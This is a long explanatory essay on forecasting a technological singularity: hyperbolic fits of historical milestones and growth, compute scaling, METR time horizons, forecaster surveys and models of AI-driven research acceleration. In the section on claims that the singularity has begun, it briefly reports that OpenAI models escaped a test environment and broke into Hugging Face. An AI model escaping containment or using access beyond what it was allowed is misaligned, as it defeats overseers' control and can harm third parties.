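Korotayev calculates a rate for each milestone on a list by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone. Modis puts 125 years between the Industrial Revolution and modern physics, for example, so the rate at the start of that gap is 1/125 of a milestone per year. Korotayev then looks for the singularity date that lets a simple curve best fit the rates.

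| List | Milestones per year in year t | Singularity | Variation the curve accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modis and Kurzweil | 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003 | 2029 | 99.89% |
| Panov | 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01 | 2027 | 99.91% |

Both exponents are close to 1 and both numerators are close to 2, so the equations place each milestone about halfway between the previous one and the singularity. Modis's early entries, for example, lie 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion, 430 million and 210 million years in the past. Kurzweil called this acceleration exponential, but Korotayev shows that an exponential curve fits the list badly.

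Korotayev admits that he had serious doubts when he first saw these lists, and he still objects to which milestones Modis and Panov chose and how they dated them. The agreement between their results persuaded him. The two worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

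### How firmly the milestones fix the date

People remember and record more of the recent past than of the distant past, and this habit alone can produce a hyperbola. If someone lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and keeps halving the distance, the gap after each event is half the time since that event. A hyperbola then fits the list perfectly, with its singularity in the year the list was written. The historian Henry Adams attempted a calculation of this kind in 1909. Korotayev reports that one version gave 1921 and another gave 2025.

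Modis's choice of events also narrows towards our own species. All of his entries from 28.5 million to 105,700 years ago concern apes, human ancestors or humans. A list that followed the evolution of insects or grasses over the same period would have different gaps between entries.

Two independent authors can share these habits, so the agreement between Modis and Panov is weaker evidence than it first appears. They used different books, but both wrote in the early 2000s and traced the path that led to modern technology.

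The near-perfect fit is also less impressive because the rates span about eight powers of ten, so even a large miss barely worsens the fit. For instance, Modis puts 1.6 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while the curve gives 1.1 million. Moving the singularity by a few decades also makes almost no difference to a milestone millions of years ago, so only the last few entries can distinguish one date from another.

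A wide range of singularity years fits Modis's published dates almost equally well. With the exponent held at 1, a curve with a singularity in 2029 accounts for 99.89% of the variation, compared with 99.87% for 2005 or 2055 and 99.81% for 2100. The result also depends on the fitting method. Panov applied his own technique to his own list of milestones and found a singularity in 2004, 23 years earlier than Korotayev found from the same list.

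The population curve has a similar weakness. *Science* published an exact day for its doomsday, but a slightly different exponent puts doomsday around 2100 and also fits reasonably well. *End of the world in 2026?*, an explainer, shows this with an adjustable version of the model.

The milestone curve is also hard to test against later events. If the equation for Modis's list had continued to hold after 1995, the next milestones would have come in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Someone who believes in the curve could name deep learning and mRNA vaccines as the first two, and two recent AI systems as the others. A sceptic could reply that none of these compares with the origin of writing. Without a rule for what counts as a milestone, almost any decade could appear to confirm the curve.

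In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev answers the objection that the apparent acceleration comes from biased perception. The objection relies on the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people judge differences in proportion to the size of what they are comparing, so ten years seem long in recent history and negligible in the Stone Age. Korotayev concedes that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but argues that real acceleration is the main explanation for these two series.

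He is probably right that the acceleration was real. Thousands of years passed between farming and writing, but only decades between the transistor and the internet. But general acceleration can happen without a singularity in 2029, and the lists cannot date one to within a few decades. Korotayev and LePoire's edited collection on the subject includes the view that there is no pattern at all.

### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

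Taken literally, the equation for Modis's list requires two major milestones a year by 2028 and about two a day just before the singularity date. Korotayev's main argument against this reading is that world population followed the same kind of hyperbola, with nearly the same date, but departed from it a few decades beforehand. Population growth now looks more like a logistic curve. He expects technology to do the same, so he reads the date as a mathematical inflection point.

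He thinks the slowdown has already begun, and cites a range of work that finds slower growth in technology and the economy since the 1970s. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) also reports slower growth in American productivity, which rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019.

The population example shows that long hyperbolic growth can end without a dramatic event, but not when the next case will end. If growth left its curve in 1973, the date at which that curve would have reached infinity no longer has any particular significance, and a change in 2029 would need another cause. The milestone data stop in the 1990s, so they can't be used to identify one. The inflection is therefore Korotayev's interpretation, supported by an analogy and by the slowdown up to 2019, and the fitted equation would be the same without it.

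### The forecast of 2018, 2030 and 2106

Korotayev described to IQ.HSE one singularity already past and another around 2106. This account comes from three researchers, two of them at HSE University, and is not an official forecast by the university. They published it in a journal as *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020). *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022), an expanded version, gives the derivation.

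It starts from a theory that Leonid Grinin had developed over almost thirty years. He divides the last 40,000 years into four cycles of technology and each cycle into six phases. The table gives the length of each phase in years, with asterisks marking forecasts.

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunter-gatherer | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
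| Craft-agrarian | 2,700 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Trade-industrial | 170 | 130 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Scientific-cybernetic | 40 | 35* | 25* | 15* | 10* | 10* |

The forecast assumes that the phases of the present cycle will shrink in roughly the same proportions as those of each completed cycle. The first phase of the present cycle ran from 1955 to 1995. In earlier cycles the first phase lasted between 1.17 and 1.31 times as long as the second, and those ratios would end the present second phase between 2026 and 2029. Grinin and colleagues give it 35 years, which puts the new acceleration in 2030. They call the lengths of the coming phases "highly hypothetical", and elsewhere in the paper they expect the current slowdown to last until the mid-2030s or early 2040s.

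The two singularity dates come from fitting the same kind of curve twice. The best date is 2018 using only the observed phases and 2106 after adding four forecast phases. Both curves account for 98% of the variation, so the quality of fit gives no reason to prefer either date. The 88-year difference comes entirely from phases that have not finished or have not begun. The 2106 date depends on assuming a new acceleration in 2030, so it can't count as evidence for one.

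The observed phases in the table don't all get shorter, as they would on a smooth hyperbola. The phase that began in 1955 lasted 40 years, compared with about 25 for the one before it. The same lengthening occurred at the start of the agrarian cycle. Grinin and colleagues treat these reversals as part of the pattern and expect another slowdown at the end of this century. They interpret 2106 as a change of direction without exceptionally fast growth.

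### Fits that give later dates

Other serious attempts to fit the same long history give dates decades away from 2030. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette published *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices*. They found that both population and economic output were compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the date as a change to a new regime, and took the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the change had already started.

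David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) addresses a weakness in the earlier smooth curves, which treat every departure from the curve as measurement error. Plagues and wars cause real departures, and a bad century leaves the next one with a lower starting point. Roodman therefore put random shocks into the growth equation, so that it produces a range of possible futures. When he fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the median date of the singularity was 2047. Growth in recent decades was slower than the model predicted from earlier data.

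Roodman did not believe in infinite output either. He took the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than a century or two of steady growth suggests. He thought that if the long pattern continued, another explosion of growth was likely, and that AI was the most plausible route to it.

The economist Robin Hanson's 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* showed that a series of exponential growth modes can fit two million years of world output without a hyperbola. Output doubled about every 230,000 years in the hunting era, about every 900 years in the farming era, and every 6 to 15 years in the industrial era, depending on the version of the model. None of these modes has a mathematical singularity. A hyperbola appears to fit them all because each new mode was so much faster than the last.

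Hanson later used the word "singularity" for the switch from one growth mode to the next. In this sense the world has already had two singularities, farming and industry, and a third would mean another jump to a faster but still steady growth rate. The economy grew roughly 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and at least 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode shortened a 15-year doubling time by similar factors, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

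Hanson thought his figures weakly suggested a new mode within the next century. He was right to be cautious, because two past transitions are too few to date a third with any precision. His model does show that the historical record is compatible with growth accelerating hugely without tending towards infinity. It also means that fitting one smooth curve to the whole record may be a poor way to date a change that happens in jumps.

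### More people, more ideas

A good fit does not explain why growth should follow the curve, and without a cause there is little reason to expect growth to keep following it. The best explanation from defenders of hyperbolic growth is a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The model has two main assumptions.

Kremer's first assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas and everyone can benefit from all of them. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. He also assumes that, for most of history, the population grew until it reached the limit of what the available technology could feed. Population then grows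 about as fast as technology does, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size:

dN/dt = aN²

where N is population and a is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting data. Korotayev (2017) describes the same loop: more people means more potential inventors, whose work raises the number of people the Earth can support.

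Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500, and they had. The connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa was ahead of the Americas, the Americas were ahead of Australia, and Australia was ahead of Tasmania. The sample is small, though, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals.

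Korotayev uses the model to defend the milestone lists. During the human part of Panov's list, the population grew by a roughly constant factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one revolution and the next. On a hyperbola, each such multiplication takes less time than the last by the same factor, so the revolutions must speed up in step with population. This explains why the two curves resemble each other in recent millennia, but it cannot explain the first eleven of Modis's 27 milestones, which came before anybody made stone tools. Korotayev cites earlier work in which he and others found similar hyperbolas in biological evolution, but those would need a cause other than inventors.

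Kremer's model also accounts for the departure from the curve. Its second assumption stopped holding when richer parents began to have fewer children, so more ideas then raised incomes instead of the number of people who have ideas. Because the model allows for this change, it gives no support to a singularity in 2026.

Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes this as the moment when the singularity "was cancelled". He adds that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers. A richer society does not have more children, but it can buy more computers, and if those computers do research, then more output again leads to more researchers. The historical data cannot show how strong this feedback loop would be, because until recently every inventor in the record was a person.

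## Dates drawn from trends in AI

Forecasters who start from trends in AI have a few years of measurements, whereas Korotayev and Roodman had thousands of years or more. Growth in the resources that go into AI systems, chiefly computing power, points to a deadline around 2030, while growth in what the systems can do points to dates from 2027 into the early 2030s.

### Growth in computing power

Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well on a huge stock of examples. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. By comparison, mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s. Six years of fourfold growth would multiply training compute by about 4,000.

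Epoch AI examined four things that might stop this growth before 2030: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency, meaning the delays that remain however many chips work in parallel. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) concludes that training runs of 2 × 10^29 calculations will likely be feasible by that year. A year later, in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch again expected scaling to continue through 2030. The 2024 analysis assessed technical feasibility, so somebody still has to decide that training runs of this size are worth the money.

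Forecasters often track effective compute because better algorithms add to the growth in hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If the two figures cover the same machines, each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

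Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) describes how Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used trends like these to predict that AI would exceed people at pretty much every task by 2027. He extended the growth in computing clusters and algorithms and added the gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing limitations such as a lack of memory. The hard step is predicting abilities from resources, because nobody knows how much effective compute it takes to replace a researcher. Without that number, input trends can show when growth will become difficult to sustain, but not when a particular ability will arrive.

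### Why 2030 is a fork

If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, spending on the largest training run must rise about 2.9-fold a year for compute to keep growing fourfold. A developer who spends $1 billion on a run today would have to spend about $540 billion six years later and $4.4 trillion two years after that. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow by only 40% a year, and the next fourfold increase would take four years instead of one.

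In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in 2025 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, its founder Benjamin Todd notes that better AI performance requires exponential growth in both investment and the research workforce. He expects bottlenecks to begin around 2030 at current rates. "Simplifying a bit", he concludes that either artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most tasks, arrives by around 2030 or progress slows significantly.

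*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, examines the slower scenario and argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050, and natural text for training would run out at around the same time as the funding. Ord expects the slowdown sooner. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

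The two branches match the two meanings of "inflection point", because progress either turns sharply upward around 2030 or begins to slow. Citing them as a forecast of an explosion in 2030 leaves out the possible slowdown.

The fork supports a weaker claim about timing. If each increase in compute has some chance of producing AGI, the chance per year is highest while compute is growing fastest and falls once growth slows. If AGI has not arrived by 2033, someone who accepts this should expect a longer wait from then than someone in 2026 did.

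The slowdown could come later if large profits from AI pay for further growth, or if AI systems that speed up research make up for a shortage of chips or people. It could also come sooner, because power stations and chip factories take time to build. Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced systems to need 100 gigawatts by 2030, the output of about a hundred typical power plants, which is impossible on that schedule according to the Nautilus article.

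### What a time horizon measures

Forecasters can extrapolate AI ability directly using METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The predicted chance is close to 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

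The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

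Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. It rose to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The estimated doubling time depends on which years it covers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Other estimates of the recent trend are close to four months.

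In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress has sped up by fitting several kinds of curve to older data and checking how well each predicted newer data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If one invention caused the acceleration, the faster rate may not last. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether the strong results of early 2026 marked a further acceleration.

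### From 16 hours to a working year

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, and seven doublings of 16 hours would reach 2,048.

The same calculation works for the 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times in five. This horizon is shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts it at about four hours for the same model, so it needs nine doublings. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates.

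| Doubling time | A working year at 50% success | A working year at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Four months | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Seven months | Spring 2030 | Mid-2031 |

A date of 2030 therefore comes from the slowest of the three rates, and that rate already looks too slow. OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there would have given about five hours by February 2026, and doubling every four months about ten. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the seven-month trend was still just possible.

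An interval that wide shifts the forecast by more than a year. With a doubling time of four months, a starting value of 66 hours in February 2026 grows to a working year in autumn 2027, while a starting value of five hours reaches that length at the end of 2028.

METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and the best models had begun to solve some of the hardest ones. The 16-hour figure is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a measurement, and all seven doublings lie beyond the range that METR could measure reliably in March.

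In November 2026 METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

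### Whether one doubling is like another

The extrapolation assumes that doubling the time horizon from 500 to 1,000 hours is about as hard as doubling it from 8 to 16. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the equivalent assumption for shorter tasks, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

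This doesn't explain away the recent acceleration. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon rose from four minutes to forty, mostly over a range where longer tasks are not much harder, yet each doubling took about six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months, over a range where longer tasks do get harder. But Fithian's result does show that tasks can get longer without getting much harder, and we can't tell from his data whether this happens again at several hundred hours.

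In another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) examined errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

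### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

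The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because each has a clear goal and a result that a computer can score. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of the project, so they resemble new hires more than experienced employees. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that none of the tasks involves working with or competing against others, and that few penalize mistakes. He also considers the sample of people too small and unrepresentative, and concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

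In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, objects that a 50% success threshold does little to measure unreliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. Nobody has comparable data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. That may be right, but a similar trend from a much lower start still means a later date.

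For forecasting automated research, the most important skill that the software tasks leave out is judgement. Researchers have to choose which questions to pursue, and may not learn for months whether they chose well. METR's November update included some work of this kind. AI models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A working-year horizon on software tasks would not by itself show that models had overcome these weaknesses.

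Naam compares METR's benchmark with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. Using figures the companies released in 2026, he calculates that their systems reach 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from the benchmark are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

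Part of the gap arises because the tasks are timed against different people, and a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's professionals. The rest seems to come from the messiness of real work.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work also doubled every four months, it would reach any given level about 20 months after the benchmark did, and the dates in the table would move from 2028 to 2030. Naam's more serious objection is that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than the benchmark horizon. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Four months are too few to establish a trend, but if the difference lasts, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

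### Forecasts and the events they date

Published forecasts combine such trends with judgement, and they date different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the current forecast of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI has a target of March 2028 for an AI researcher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds for an AI system that builds its own successor without human involvement.

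Other forecasts concern general ability. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and on the first general AI system. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting other events). *The case for AGI by 2030* includes a result from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers.

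| Forecast | Event | Date | Kind of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Likely, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | 2027 / end of 2028 | 30% / 60% chance |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Combined user forecast |
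| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Combined user forecast |
| AI Impacts survey | AI does all tasks better than a human | 2032 | 25% chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |

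None of these events is a mathematical singularity, and most could happen without an intelligence explosion. The AI Impacts respondents gave only about even odds that an explosion would follow once AI could do all tasks.

The wording of a question alone can change the forecast date by years. The two Metaculus questions have similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900, but their dates are four years apart. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to do "all tasks" much earlier than they expected it to automate all jobs, though a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Todd suspects that they hadn't thought about it very carefully, or that they expected people to keep preferring humans in some jobs.

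The dates also differ in kind. A forecast of a 25% chance by 2032 could have a median decades later. Clark's odds pass 50% during 2028, while OpenAI's March 2028 date is a company goal.

After allowing for all this, the forecasters still disagree. Differences in definition could easily explain why forecasts for automated research vary by about two years, but the gap between 2032 and 2050 is harder to explain that way. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is demanding, but its panel must also expect much slower progress on difficult, judgement-heavy work than the AI Futures Project does. Todd gives superforecasters little weight because they know little about AI, made badly wrong forecasts of compute, and earned their records on near-term political events. People who work in AI have their own bias, since those who expect rapid progress are more likely to choose the field.

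### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project has moved its own dates by as much as some of these forecasts differ from one another. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. According to a later note, 2027 was the team's single most likely year when they published the scenario, and their medians were somewhat later.

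At the end of 2025 the group moved its dates later. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group's new model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave his own date as "around 2030". By August 2026 he thought it as likely as not that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November the group announced that all its forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

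The November change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which put actual progress five months ahead of the 2027 scenario on that measure. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3-fold or as high as threefold. Outsiders cannot narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

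Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance of an enormous disaster within six months. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a few years away. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute forecasts in the table predate METR's assessment, so they may have changed since.

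### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some people say the singularity is already happening. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Elon Musk had said much the same in January.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus replies that neither man has defined the term, and argues that it hasn't happened under any of several definitions. If it means technology beyond human control, it hasn't arrived, because people can still switch the systems off. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marcus notes that a person at OpenAI had started that test, and that the company's ordinary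 safeguards were not in place. If the singularity means merging with machines through brain implants, as Kurzweil hopes, that hasn't happened either. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, AI must first match the best people at everything. Marcus had listed ten things such a system should be able to do, and by his count current AI can do at most two. He doubts that a singularity will come this decade, or that any single moment will ever deserve the name.

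Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in the University of Sydney article that today's systems cannot improve themselves because their internal numbers stay fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from doing so. They are right about a single model, but that doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's argument only requires machines that design better machines, and a fixed model can help train its successor. Riemer and Peter's stronger point is that people still start and direct each round of training. Three months later, METR assessed Anthropic and found that people still controlled the research there, although AI was speeding it up considerably.

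Altman's remark could still be defended under the loosest definition, which only requires change too fast to foresee. The AI Futures Project's forecast moved by years within twelve months, so even specialists struggle to foresee AI progress. But forecasters can also disagree widely about a slow process, and the fact that AI is hard to predict is weak evidence that it has made the rest of the world unpredictable.

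### How earlier forecasts fared

The best-known errors are forecasts that set the date too early. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, thought in the 1970s that human-level machines were a few years away. Musk promised AGI by 2025. The Nautilus article also counts Vinge's 1993 essay as a failure because the essay predicted a singularity within 30 years, though Vinge's range of dates runs to 2030.

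*AI 2027* made predictions that people can check sooner. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

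Sceptics and cautious forecasters have also been wrong. If METR's central estimates are right, horizons in the following year were longer than the seven-month doubling time in its first paper implied. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites, among others, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic before it investigated.

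It is too early to judge Marcus's record. In November 2025, when Kokotajlo pushed his dates later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027, and noted that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't come this decade. A year later, Kokotajlo was again forecasting automated research in 2027, and Marcus had not changed his mind.

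Recent errors in forecasting measurable progress have been fairly small. If progress runs at 75% of the expected pace, an event forecast for two years ahead arrives eight months late. Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do all human work is more than 45 years overdue. No trend line measured progress toward that point at the time, and none measures it well now.

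## Whether AI research by AI speeds itself up

A company with AI researchers as good as its human ones would make faster progress, but its progress wouldn't necessarily keep getting faster. Automation might make AI research ten times as fast and leave it at that speed. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in the AI researchers speeds up their work enough that the next improvement comes sooner, even though it is usually harder to find.

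### How better software adds researchers

The loop starts when AI systems do research that produces better algorithms. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which find further improvements faster. Each round can be short because it doesn't require building a chip factory.

GovAI estimates that this workforce could number 20 million AI researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction (2 million to 200 million). The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI's computers can generate (a token is a word or part of a word). It divides that by 500,000, which is about how many tokens models produced on average on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about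 as much to run as today's systems, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for customers.

The GovAI paper came out in September 2026 and has 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The group thinks an explosion is possible but calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They don't predict when one would happen, but their tentative extrapolation of METR's time horizons suggests that AI systems will complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. An explosion might or might not follow from that automation.

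### What the returns ratio measures

In Charles Jones's model of research, the percentage growth rate of software quality A depends on A itself and on the amount of research labour L:

(dA/dt) / A = L^λ / A^β

The top of the fraction, λ, shows how much extra researchers help, and the bottom, β, shows how much harder each further improvement becomes. GovAI uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.64 times as fast. Doubling software quality makes progress about half as fast if the workforce stays the same, because the easier ideas have already been found. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce, which makes progress 2.64/2.01, or 1.31, times as fast.

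Progress accelerates in this model if λ is larger than β, so that the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but there is a simpler way to get their ratio. Suppose software has improved at a steady percentage rate while the research workforce has grown. For the fraction above to stay constant, its top and bottom must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software quality. Rearranging gives

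r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research labour

r is the number of times software quality doubles while research labour doubles once. If r is ½, software quality doubles only after labour has doubled twice. When AIs do the research, each doubling of software quality would supply only one doubling of labour, so progress would slow down. If r is 2, each doubling of labour brings two doublings of software quality, and progress accelerates.

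### Estimates of the ratio

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers in the field. Software was probably improving faster, which puts r above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research, also in 2025. They measured labour by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. According to GovAI, their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and GovAI averaged their values of λ and β to get its own. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which no acceleration would occur.

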